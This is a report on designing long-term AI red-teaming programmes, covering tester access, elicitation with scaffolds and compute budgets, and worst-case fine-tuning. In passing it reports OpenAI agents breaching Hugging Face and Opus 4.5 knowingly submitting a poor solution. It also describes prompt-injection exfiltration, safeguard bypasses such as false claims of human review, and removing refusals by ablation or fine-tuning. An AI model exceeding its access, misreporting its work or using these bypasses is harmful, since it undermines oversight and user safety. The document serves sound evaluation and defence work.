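# Designing AI red-teaming programmes that last for years and give testers enough access

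## What an AI red team does and why a test at release is not enough

An AI red team is a group of people, often directing automated tools, who try to make an AI system fail or show a dangerous capability. They may coax a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon, or hide instructions on a web page so that an AI agent reading it copies out its user's private files. The developer uses what they find to fix the system and to decide whether, and to whom, to release it. Testers from outside the company have often had only days to work and could do little more than type requests and read the answers.

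*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a think tank, used red for the Soviet Union in simulations for the American government. In the 1980s the National Security Agency set independent teams to attack classified computer systems as a real intruder would, and private companies later hired similar teams to test their own defences. Few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise held until then.

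A cybersecurity red team usually has a clear goal, to get into a network or a building without permission. But people disagree about what counts as "breaking" a language model, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out in its 2025 account of a workshop on AI testing. The 2023 US executive order on AI defined red-teaming broadly, as organised testing for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) objected that this definition leaves open who should take part, with what resources, and what should happen to the risks they find.

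A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so anyone can use it to compare two models. A red team adapts each attempt to what it learned from the last one. This makes its results hard to compare, but lets it find failures that nobody had written a question to test for. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

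*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which ends in an assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. A red team gives no such assurance. Feffer and colleagues also pass on a warning from the older security literature that people who mistake a red-team exercise for an audit may share less about their weaknesses.

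### What the testers have in front of them

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between a model and a system. The model is the trained core that makes predictions or decisions. The system is one or more models joined to data inputs, software, hardware and an interface. An app that lets a language model read search results can fail because of what the search engine returns, and CSET notes that testers who attack only the model will miss this. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) goes further and treats AI red-teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming, in which testers also attack the ordinary software around the model.

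Training sets a model's weights, the large collection of numbers that determines how it responds. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. The checkpoint testers see before release may differ from the one customers get.

Developers add safeguards to a capable model to stop people from using it for harm. For example, they may train the model to refuse certain requests or add a filter that blocks suspicious inputs. Testers want access to a helpful-only model, which is a version the developer has not trained to refuse. When a guarded model fails to produce a working attack plan, testers cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or its safeguards prevented it. CSET suggests always including an unguarded version when the aim is to test safeguards, so that testers can compare it with the guarded one.

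How far testers can see into all this depends on their access:

- With black-box access, the tester sends inputs and sees outputs, and nothing else.
- With grey-box access, the tester also gets some internals or variants, such as the model's written reasoning, a helpful-only version, or permission to fine-tune the model (to train it further on chosen examples).
- With white-box access, the tester can examine and alter the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes as it works.

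Definitions of "black-box" access vary, so two reports of "black-box testing" can describe quite different tests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts access to written reasoning and helpful-only models as black-box, and fine-tuning as white-box.

### What a clean result is worth

A red team needs only one transcript to show that a model can give working help with a cyberattack, provided someone competent checks that the help works, since testers sometimes overestimate a danger. The transcript does not show how often the failure will occur or how much damage it would do.

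If the same team tries and finds nothing, we learn much less. The model may lack the capability, or the testers may have run out of time, known too little about the subject, or had the wrong kind of access. Missing a problem that exists is called a false negative, and outsiders can't distinguish it from a correct finding that there is no problem. CSET complains that people often treat red-teaming as a guarantee when it can only indicate how a model might fail.

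A safeguard that fails half the time against an attacker who makes ten attempts can still pass a brief test most of the time. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting (1 − *p*)^10 to one half gives a *p* of about 0.067. A tester who tried once against such a safeguard would fail to break it 93 times in 100, and one who tried five times would still fail 71 times in 100. This calculation is crude because it treats all safeguards as equally strong and ignores what real attackers learn from each refusal.

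Brief tests are also common. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, two outside evaluators, had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The questions any exercise must answer

The value of a clean result therefore depends on how the testers got it. Feffer and colleagues drew this conclusion from the first wave of exercises on language models, which covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and the DEF CON event. They then wrote a bank of questions based on the gaps they found.

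Before the exercise, the organisers should be able to say which version they are testing, which safeguards are switched on, what harm they are looking for and what would count as success. They should also be able to say who is on the team, what time, computing power and access the testers have, and whether those resources match a real adversary's. Afterwards, they should be able to say who reads the results, who has to act on them, and how anyone will check that the fixes worked.

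The red-teaming exercises varied widely. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the exercises lasted six or seven months before release. Some testers with little time kept producing the same kind of harm because it was easy, so harms that were harder to produce may not have been tested. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of what went wrong, and none came with a full account of its cost.

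All six exercises found problems, and none led a developer to withhold its model. That alone proves little, because a developer can fix a fault and then reasonably release the model. But developers often gave no details of their fixes, so outsiders couldn't judge them. Feffer and colleagues also note that an internal team may never recommend blocking its employer's product, while an external team that does recommend it usually has no power to stop the release.

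### One test, from threat model to report

OpenAI's published procedure is a good example of an ordinary pre-release test done with some care. Its 2024 campaign for GPT-4o, a model that can listen and speak, went roughly as follows.

Red teaming at OpenAI starts with threat modelling, in which the company's own staff list and rank the harms a new model might make possible. They consider early test results, problems with previous models and the ways people are likely to use the new one. Ahmad and colleagues want each area of testing to have a hypothesis about what the risk is, who or what would cause it and who would be harmed. The list guides whom OpenAI recruits as testers, and the testers can add to it. For GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers, who between them spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries, according to the company's entry in the OECD's *Pilot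 for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. But the developer's guesses about its own product still influence who is on the team, and CSET warns that blind spots in those guesses carry over into the testing.

OpenAI next decides which versions of the model the testers will see. Testing an early checkpoint without safeguards reveals the model's underlying capabilities, but some findings will be out of date by release. With a later checkpoint, testers can test the safeguards but learn less about those capabilities. The GPT-4o testers had access to several checkpoints over several months, at different stages of training and safeguard development.

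The testers then need access to the system. A programming interface lets them run large numbers of prompts by script. The consumer product shows them what ordinary users will see, and a purpose-built platform can display several answers side by side. They record each finding in a standard format, usually with the prompt, the output, the type of harm, a severity rating and the reasons for that rating.

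OpenAI staff compare the testers' findings with the company's policies. Sometimes no policy fits, and they have to write one or change what they want the model to do. GPT-4o's testers found that the model occasionally replied in an imitation of the user's voice, which nobody had intended. OpenAI built protections against this and tests that detect when the output departs from the approved voices.

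Those repeatable tests are the part of a campaign that lasts. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, staff had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the red team's. They then used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the language model passing requests to DALL-E 3 either refused these prompts or rewrote them safely. OpenAI publishes a summary in a system card, the document it releases alongside a major model.

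OpenAI has expanded this procedure since 2024. For its o3 model, it also gave early versions to specialist organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and the US and UK government institutes, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). It has also automated some of the attacks. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained by having it attack other models over many rounds while they learned to resist. OpenAI says that training GPT-5.6 against this attacker made it the company's most robust release so far, but this is its own assessment, and most of the effort went into a single type of attack, hidden instructions.

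### Before and after the test

The whole procedure is timed to the model's public release. Yet a developer's staff and automated agents can use a model well before then, and Brundage and colleagues note that some dangerous systems may never leave the company. A test at launch comes too late for models already in use internally and never happens for those that are not released. Harm can start inside a developer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's own agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026.

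An AI system keeps changing after it is tested and released. The developer alters the model and its safeguards, and users apply it to tasks that no tester tried. Post-training enhancements, such as new tools, better prompting or further fine-tuning, can make the model more capable without training a new one from scratch. Ahmad and colleagues list such changes among the limits of their own method, since the findings may describe a system that no longer exists. Brundage and colleagues think that even a sound audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

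A developer's options for dealing with a fault found after release depend on how it released the model. A hosted model runs on servers that the developer controls, and users reach it over the internet, so the developer can add a filter, retrain the model or switch it off. Anthropic's work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a team of government scientists, showed that users could get round its safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in the text. *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*, by Rozen and Godoy, reports that Anthropic says it patched both holes. A patch cannot undo harm already done, but it stops other users from exploiting the same hole.

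A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after release. Anyone can download the weights, and every copy keeps working whatever the developer later learns. People who have a copy can also train the refusals out of it. The developer can publish a safer successor but cannot make anyone switch. The test before release is therefore the last one that can change the decision to publish, so it has to cover what a determined user might do to the weights afterwards. This matters beyond the companies that publish weights, because the 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A capability that safeguards block on a hosted model today may soon be available in an open-weight model that nobody can recall.

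Anyone designing a red-teaming programme therefore has to work out two things. The first is how testers can examine a model now for what it will be able to do in later years, with tools and methods that do not yet exist. The second is what access, time, staff, authority and protection a developer must give testers. This can go as far as the embedded assessments that began in 2026, in which outside evaluators work inside the company.

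## How a released model gains capability without being retrained

People can get a released model to do increasingly hard tasks while its weights stay unchanged. Three processes add to what a released model can do, and an outsider who sees only the product can easily confuse them.

Users and other companies get better results from a fixed model over time by writing better prompts, building better software around it and letting it work longer on each task. Because the model itself does not change, a tester can vary everything else and measure the difference. Most of the evidence in this section comes from such comparisons.

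The developer may also add features to the product or put a newer checkpoint behind the same name. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks.

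A released model can also gain capability when people connect it to new tools, data and machines. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers linked copies of GPT-4 to web search, equipment manuals and a liquid-handling robot. When told to synthesise ibuprofen, the system looked up a procedure and wrote the code to run the robot. Many tools are available to agents, and AISI drew on 177,000 of them for one analysis of what agents do. As the price per token (a word or piece of a word) falls, more people can also afford to run a model for a long time.

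### Five kinds of enhancement

Davidson and colleagues sort post-training enhancements into five kinds, some of which need a little fine-tuning.

A model can use tools for tasks it does badly. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights), learned through fine-tuning to call a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. It then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on questions about facts, mathematics and dates, but was no better at translation, even though it could call the translator.

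Prompting changes only the model's input. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user includes a few examples with the reasoning written out, and the model then works through its own steps before answering.

Scaffolding helps a model do tasks that need more than a single prompt and response, such as those with many parts or a lot of trial and error. A scaffold lets copies of the model divide up the work, keep notes and run code. One scaffold, LATS, has the model try several next steps, test them, reflect on what failed and continue from the most promising one. On a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 using LATS outscored GPT-4 using basic prompting.

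A model can also write many solutions and submit only one. The simplest way to choose is a majority vote. Another way is to fine-tune a second copy of the model as a verifier that rates each solution.

Better data makes fine-tuning more effective. Cleaning up scientific papers for training often strips out mathematical symbols. Google researchers fine-tuned their PaLM model on text that kept the symbols. On two hard sets of mathematics and science problems, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter version beat the original 540-billion-parameter version.

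The table gives one example of each kind, with Davidson and colleagues' estimates of its benefit and cost. They express the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement.

| Kind | Example | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
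| Prompting | Chain of thought | About 9 on several benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS | Above 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| Choice among solutions | Verifier rating 100 answers | Above 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | About 200 times |
| Data | Cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science and technical subjects, above 67 on mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

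### Putting the gains on one scale

Five extra points on a mathematics test and five on a reading test are not the same amount of progress. Davidson and colleagues introduced the CEG to get round this, and they define it in four steps:

1. Train a model with an amount of compute *C*, used as efficiently as possible, and measure its performance *p* without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance *p\** of a model trained with the same compute *C*, this time with the enhancement.
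3. Estimate the compute *C′* that an equally well-trained model would need to reach *p\** without the enhancement.
4. Divide one by the other: CEG = *C′*/*C*.

Often the available comparisons give only a lower bound on how much extra training compute an improvement is worth. Toolformer's original training took about 1.5 × 10^22 arithmetic operations and GPT-3's took about 3.1 × 10^23, roughly 20 times as many. Toolformer, the smaller model, still outperformed GPT-3 on the questions tested when it used tools, so on those questions the tools were worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

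"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" found that most of the enhancements it studied had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 5, meaning that they improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Some had a CEG above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The paper puts the compute for training GPT-4 at around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. A great many organisations could pay for the enhancement, beyond the very few that can pay for the training run.

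These figures date from 2023 and describe models that newer ones have since surpassed, and the method had weaknesses even then. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on results in other people's papers. Researchers who invent a technique tend to test it on tasks where it works well. A CEG can also be high because extra training barely improves scores on a particular test, so even a modest gain from a technique equates to a lot of training. For cleaned data combined with majority voting, one way of estimating the CEG gave 1.2 million on a mathematics benchmark, and Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates implausible. When they repeated the chain-of-thought calculation with more recent models, the gains were smaller. For many scaffolds the CEG is meaningless, because no model can do the task without a scaffold, however much compute went into training it.

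With those reservations, a CEG can be turned into time. If developers increase training compute *g*-fold each year, compute grows by a factor of *g*^*t* in *t* years. Setting this equal to the CEG gives

*t* = ln(CEG) / ln(*g*).

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates *g* at 5. At that rate, a CEG of 5 is equivalent to one year of growth in training compute, and a CEG of 20 to about 1.9 years. If compute grew only threefold a year, the same gains would be equivalent to about 1.5 and 2.7 years. The formula covers only growth in compute, and it applies only to the kind of task used to measure the CEG. For example, a calculator may put a model two years ahead in arithmetic without improving its performance in chemistry.

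If someone applies three enhancements with a CEG of 5 each, the combined gain depends on how much their effects overlap. If all three correct the same mistakes, the second and third add nothing and the combined gain is still 5. If each removes a separate obstacle, the gains multiply to 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. At *g* = 5, a gain of 5 is equivalent to one year and a gain of 125 to three. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined gain usually falls well short of the product, but they had too little data to say by how much.

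AlphaCode, a programming model, is one of the few cases in which researchers added enhancements one at a time. The first and smallest change moved the score from 6.7% to 6.6%, and the next five took it to 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. Half of the additions lowered the score slightly, and all six together helped about as much as a sixfold increase in compute, so multiplying the gains from separate enhancements can badly overstate the total.

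Davidson and colleagues concluded that testers should use the best enhancements available and treat the dangerous capability they measure as a minimum, perhaps adding a safety buffer for later improvements. This conclusion does not depend on the exact numbers.

### AISI's study of inference compute

The easiest enhancement is to let the model work longer on a task. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI studied how much this changes test results. They used tokens to measure inference compute, which is the computing a model uses while it works.

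The main experiment covered six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI between May 2025 and March 2026. It ran all six on the same five benchmarks with the same simple scaffold, a loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks, though not every model was tested on all seven.

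The budgets were 10 to 1,000 times the usual defaults. A model could use 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt in the main experiment, and 50 or 100 million in the cyber tests. When an attempt's text passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised its earlier work and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers, but a separate model ended the attempt after three equivalent answers in a row. Each model made five attempts at every task under each of two conditions. In the first, it was told after each submission whether the answer was right, or given a partial score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. In the second, it was told only that its answer had been saved.

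The next table shows how much the average score rose between the budget typical of published evaluations and the study's budget. Gains are in percentage points, except on HealthBench, which has its own scale.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.67 ± 10.99 | 11.94 ± 10.08 | 11.39 ± 12.80 |
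| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.87 ± 10.40 | 15.47 ± 12.26 | 8.27 ± 7.51 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 932,000 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.26 ± 0.99 | 1.20 ± 0.54 | 1.32 ± 1.36 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 473,000 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.27 ± 0.31 | 0.27 ± 0.30 | 0.27 ± 0.35 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.32 ± 0.42 | 0.54 ± 0.51 | 0.11 ± 0.17 |

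The averages for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam hide large differences, as the margins show, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

Extra computing does help with programming, though the two software rows could suggest otherwise. Where published budgets cover a range, McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from the top of the range. On TerminalBench, the top corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours, while the median task has a limit of 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later post on the same research, starts from a lower point and reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

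McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether scores were still rising when the budget ran out. They took the gain from the last doubling of the budget and scaled it up to a tenfold increase. They counted the curve as level if the result was less than one percentage point, which corresponds to a gain of less than about 0.3 points from the last doubling.

On TerminalBench, all six models' scores were still rising at 10 million tokens, and on a set of 71 short hacking challenges, all ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million. Three of the five models that tried The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, were also still improving. Of the other two, the oldest had probably got as far as it could, and the newest, Mythos Preview, had levelled off at a high score. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. Results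 on SWE-Bench Pro followed no clear pattern. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, only Claude Opus 4.6 was still improving at the limit. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

### Why small budgets understate newer models more

McFadyen and colleagues compared model generations task by task on six benchmarks. Newer models could solve more tasks than older ones on all six, were more consistent on the tasks they could solve on five, and used fewer tokens on four. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking challenges, the newly solvable tasks were mostly the harder ones.

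Harder tasks tend to need more tokens. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking challenges, AISI compared the fewest tokens an agent used to complete each task with the time a skilled person would need. Agents used thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute and millions for one that takes an hour, and AISI estimates that a week's work would take billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and new models have improved most on those tasks. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

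AISI also calculated each model's time horizon in hacking, defined here as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, the horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the measured trend was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An evaluator who keeps to a small budget so that results stay comparable may therefore underestimate both the latest model's capability and how fast the next models will improve.

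An ordinary attacker can also afford a long attempt. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's March 2026 work with the security company Irregular, the average 50-million-token attempt cost about $10. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens produced the first solutions to about 8% of AISI's tasks.

In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its submissions was right, even in the condition without feedback, but a real user would have to know which one to trust. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores without feedback fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it. This problem matters less for hacking, because the attacker can see whether the break-in worked.

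In another respect, the study probably understates what models can do, because it used one simple scaffold and no elaborate search. McFadyen and colleagues call their results a conservative lower bound.

### The same model with a better scaffold

In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5's score on the public benchmark CORE-Bench nearly doubled within about a week of the score's publication, because the model was run in a different scaffold. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. A leaderboard team at Princeton University had reported 42% using its own scaffold. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher, then told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the team checked this and got 78%. Fixing grading errors in nine tasks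 raised the score to 95%, so 36 of the 53 points gained came from the scaffold and 17 from the corrected grading.

The better scaffold also cost less. The leaderboard's pages *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code* list $169 for the run that scored 42% and $87 for the one that scored 78%.

But the older Claude Opus 4.1 scored lower in Claude Code (42%) than in the Princeton scaffold (51%). The team was not sure why. Anthropic may have tuned its later models to work with its own scaffold, or detailed instructions that helped weaker models may hinder stronger ones. Either way, testing a new model in a scaffold that worked well for an older one can underestimate the new model's capability.

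Other measurements also show models scoring higher with a different scaffold. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), where "harness" is another word for a scaffold, Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. *StarHarness* (2026) describes a scaffold that its developers improved by automated search while running it with GPT-5.4, then froze and gave to other models. On ITBench, one of their three benchmarks, GPT-5.5 rose from 50.8% to 78.7%. Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, rose from 25.6% to 70.0%, which is higher than GPT-5.5's score with the old scaffold.

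Gains like these can shrink on unfamiliar tasks, because a search may tailor the scaffold to the benchmark. *Raven* (2026) reports a stricter experiment, in which the search did not use the test tasks. The resulting scaffold still improved a fixed Qwen3.6-27B on all seven benchmarks, by up to 15.4 percentage points.

AI systems can now do some of this work themselves. In *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for testing whether AI agents can improve AI systems, Claude Opus 5 rewrote a scaffold and raised the number of command-line tasks solved from 6 to 10 out of 30, without changing the underlying weights. The sample is small, and the score comes from the tasks used during development. But if the work needs fewer skilled people, more of it will happen after a model's release.

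Almost all of these comparisons are between two scaffolds tested at around the same time. Tests of a model long after its release are rarer. The closest example is METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated the time horizons of 14 existing models with new tasks and new testing software. Most results fell within the earlier margins of error. METR had earlier estimates for 33 models but did not redo them all, partly because some were no longer available to the public. Because the tasks changed along with the software, the results provide little evidence of what better scaffolds alone would have added.

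### Where more compute or scaffolding added little

METR has also tested whether specialised scaffolds outperform its general-purpose ones, and did not find that they do. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, and compared the results with those from METR's general-purpose scaffolds. To allow for chance, it repeated the comparison on many random resamplings of the results. Claude Code did better than METR's scaffold in 50.7% of these, about what chance would give, and Codex did better in 14.5%. Raising Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its time horizon.

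He suggests that Claude Code and Codex do less well when no person checks in on them, as was the case in METR's tests. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 drew up a four-step plan, realised at step four that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

This is the same model and product that did so well on CORE-Bench. Both results make sense if the gain from a new scaffold depends on the one it replaces. METR had already found that Opus 4.5 did better in one of its general scaffolds and GPT-5 in the other, and it used the better one for each. The Princeton scaffold may have limited Opus 4.5's performance. If so, a tester who has already put serious work into elicitation should expect a smaller gain from the next scaffold than one who has not.

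How much extra compute helps also depends on the task. AISI thinks it helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit, and little when feedback is weak or missing. That fits the flat HealthBench curves. Yet when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same number of tokens among ten separate attempts, the share of HealthBench tasks with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, the gain was only about three points. A flat curve therefore shows that one way of using compute has stopped helping, but another may still work, at least for someone who can pick out the good answer.

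*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that switching scaffolds can change which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score. A red team worried about one particular attack could therefore miss the first time the model succeeds at it if the team tracks only that score.

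## Testing now for capabilities that will appear later

Red teams cannot use tools that do not exist yet, but they can get the best performance possible from a model today, fine-tune it on the dangerous task as a stand-in for later techniques, extrapolate from the performance curves they have measured, and leave a safety margin for whatever they missed. These methods fail in different ways, so a careful test uses all of them.

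### Getting the most out of the model today

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do on a task. The findings on scaffolds and computing budgets suggest doing it roughly like this:

1. Start from a helpful-only version, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.
2. Run it in several scaffolds, including any that its developer built for it, and keep the best.
3. Raise the token budget until the score stops rising or the money runs out.
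4. Make many attempts at each task. If an attacker could tell which attempt worked, as with a break-in, count the task as solved when any attempt succeeds.
5. Read the failed attempts and separate refusals and software faults from a real lack of ability.

Testing for later capabilities takes an unguarded model, people who know the subject and a large computing budget, and it still gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that more effort cannot turn this into an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of a model. On the CyberSecEval 2 test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. Project Naptime then ran the same model in a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt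 and 100% when allowed several attempts.

To assess the risk of people misusing a model, testers only have to elicit more capability from it than attackers can. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle for a hosted model, because testers can use a helpful-only version and fine-tune it, while attackers cannot unless they steal the weights. Testers lose that advantage once the developer publishes the weights. The advantage also doesn't help them assess a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, since it might use abilities that no human has managed to elicit.

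### Fine-tuning as a stand-in for later techniques

Testers don't know which prompts, scaffolds or datasets people will come up with over the next few years. They can instead train the model on the dangerous task itself and assume that this draws out about as much capability as years of outside work would. That is a reasonable guess, because fine-tuning is cheap and many outsiders will do it anyway. The assumption fails when there is nothing to train on. Barnett and Thiergart point out that if a model could discover kinds of security flaw that no human knows about, nobody could write the training examples.

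The simplest version only removes the model's refusals. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) published software that does this to open-weight models and compares each model before and after. They tried it on Meta's Llama 3 (1 to 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion). One technique fine-tunes the model on just 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The other, refusal ablation, needs no training. It finds the direction in the model's activations associated with refusing, then edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce activations along that direction.

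Dombrowski and colleagues then measured the model's compliance and accuracy. Compliance is the share of dangerous requests, such as questions about making biological weapons, that the model answers. Accuracy is its score on a multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge, using its most likely answer even if it would have refused. They multiplied the two to estimate the model's "effective dangerous capabilities", and called the difference between the estimates before and after removal the safety gap.

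On biology, most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while versions with their safeguards removed complied with up to 95%. Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, so refusal training had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

The gap also grew with model size, because larger models were more accurate. If compliance rises from 5% to 95%, the product of compliance and accuracy rises from about 0.03 to 0.52 for a model with 55% accuracy, and from about 0.04 to 0.81 for one with 85%. A tester who saw only the guarded versions would think the large and small models were about equally safe.

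Fine-tuning models to remove their refusals usually lowered the rated quality of their answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while refusal ablation hardly affected it. A red team that degrades a model while removing its refusals may therefore underestimate how capable a more careful attacker's version would be.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Developers of other open models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, which is little help in judging how dangerous an attacker could make it by modifying it.

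The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch. They acted as this attacker themselves, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for giving the answers its trainers want. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities.

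For biology, researchers trained OpenAI's gpt-oss to browse the web while it reasoned, using public and internal datasets. Early trials had shown that it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into real protocols and then trained gpt-oss to spot them.

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 hacking challenges, giving it access to a command line and a browser. They blocked websites that contained solutions and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

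The main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had already judged below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model is at the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The fine-tuned biology model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four benchmarks and scored lower on the other three. On four further tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's open-weight R1 with browsing. It did worse than human experts at debugging protocols. But on long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%, while the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer.

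Training barely helped with hacking. Scores on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the five cyber ranges without hints. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing gave it useful information in only 4%. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools or giving up too early on a promising approach.

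OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after fine-tuning. OpenAI released the weights.

This is the clearest published case of a developer testing for a release it could not undo. But most of the hacking failures are the kind a better scaffold might fix. Wallace and colleagues used fairly basic scaffolds, and they acknowledge that ones which share work among several agents have done better elsewhere. Their training data was also small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Someone might also make the model more capable in biology by training it on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The study is good evidence of what a skilled team could do with the model in mid-2025, but weaker evidence of what people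 will do with the same weights in 2028.

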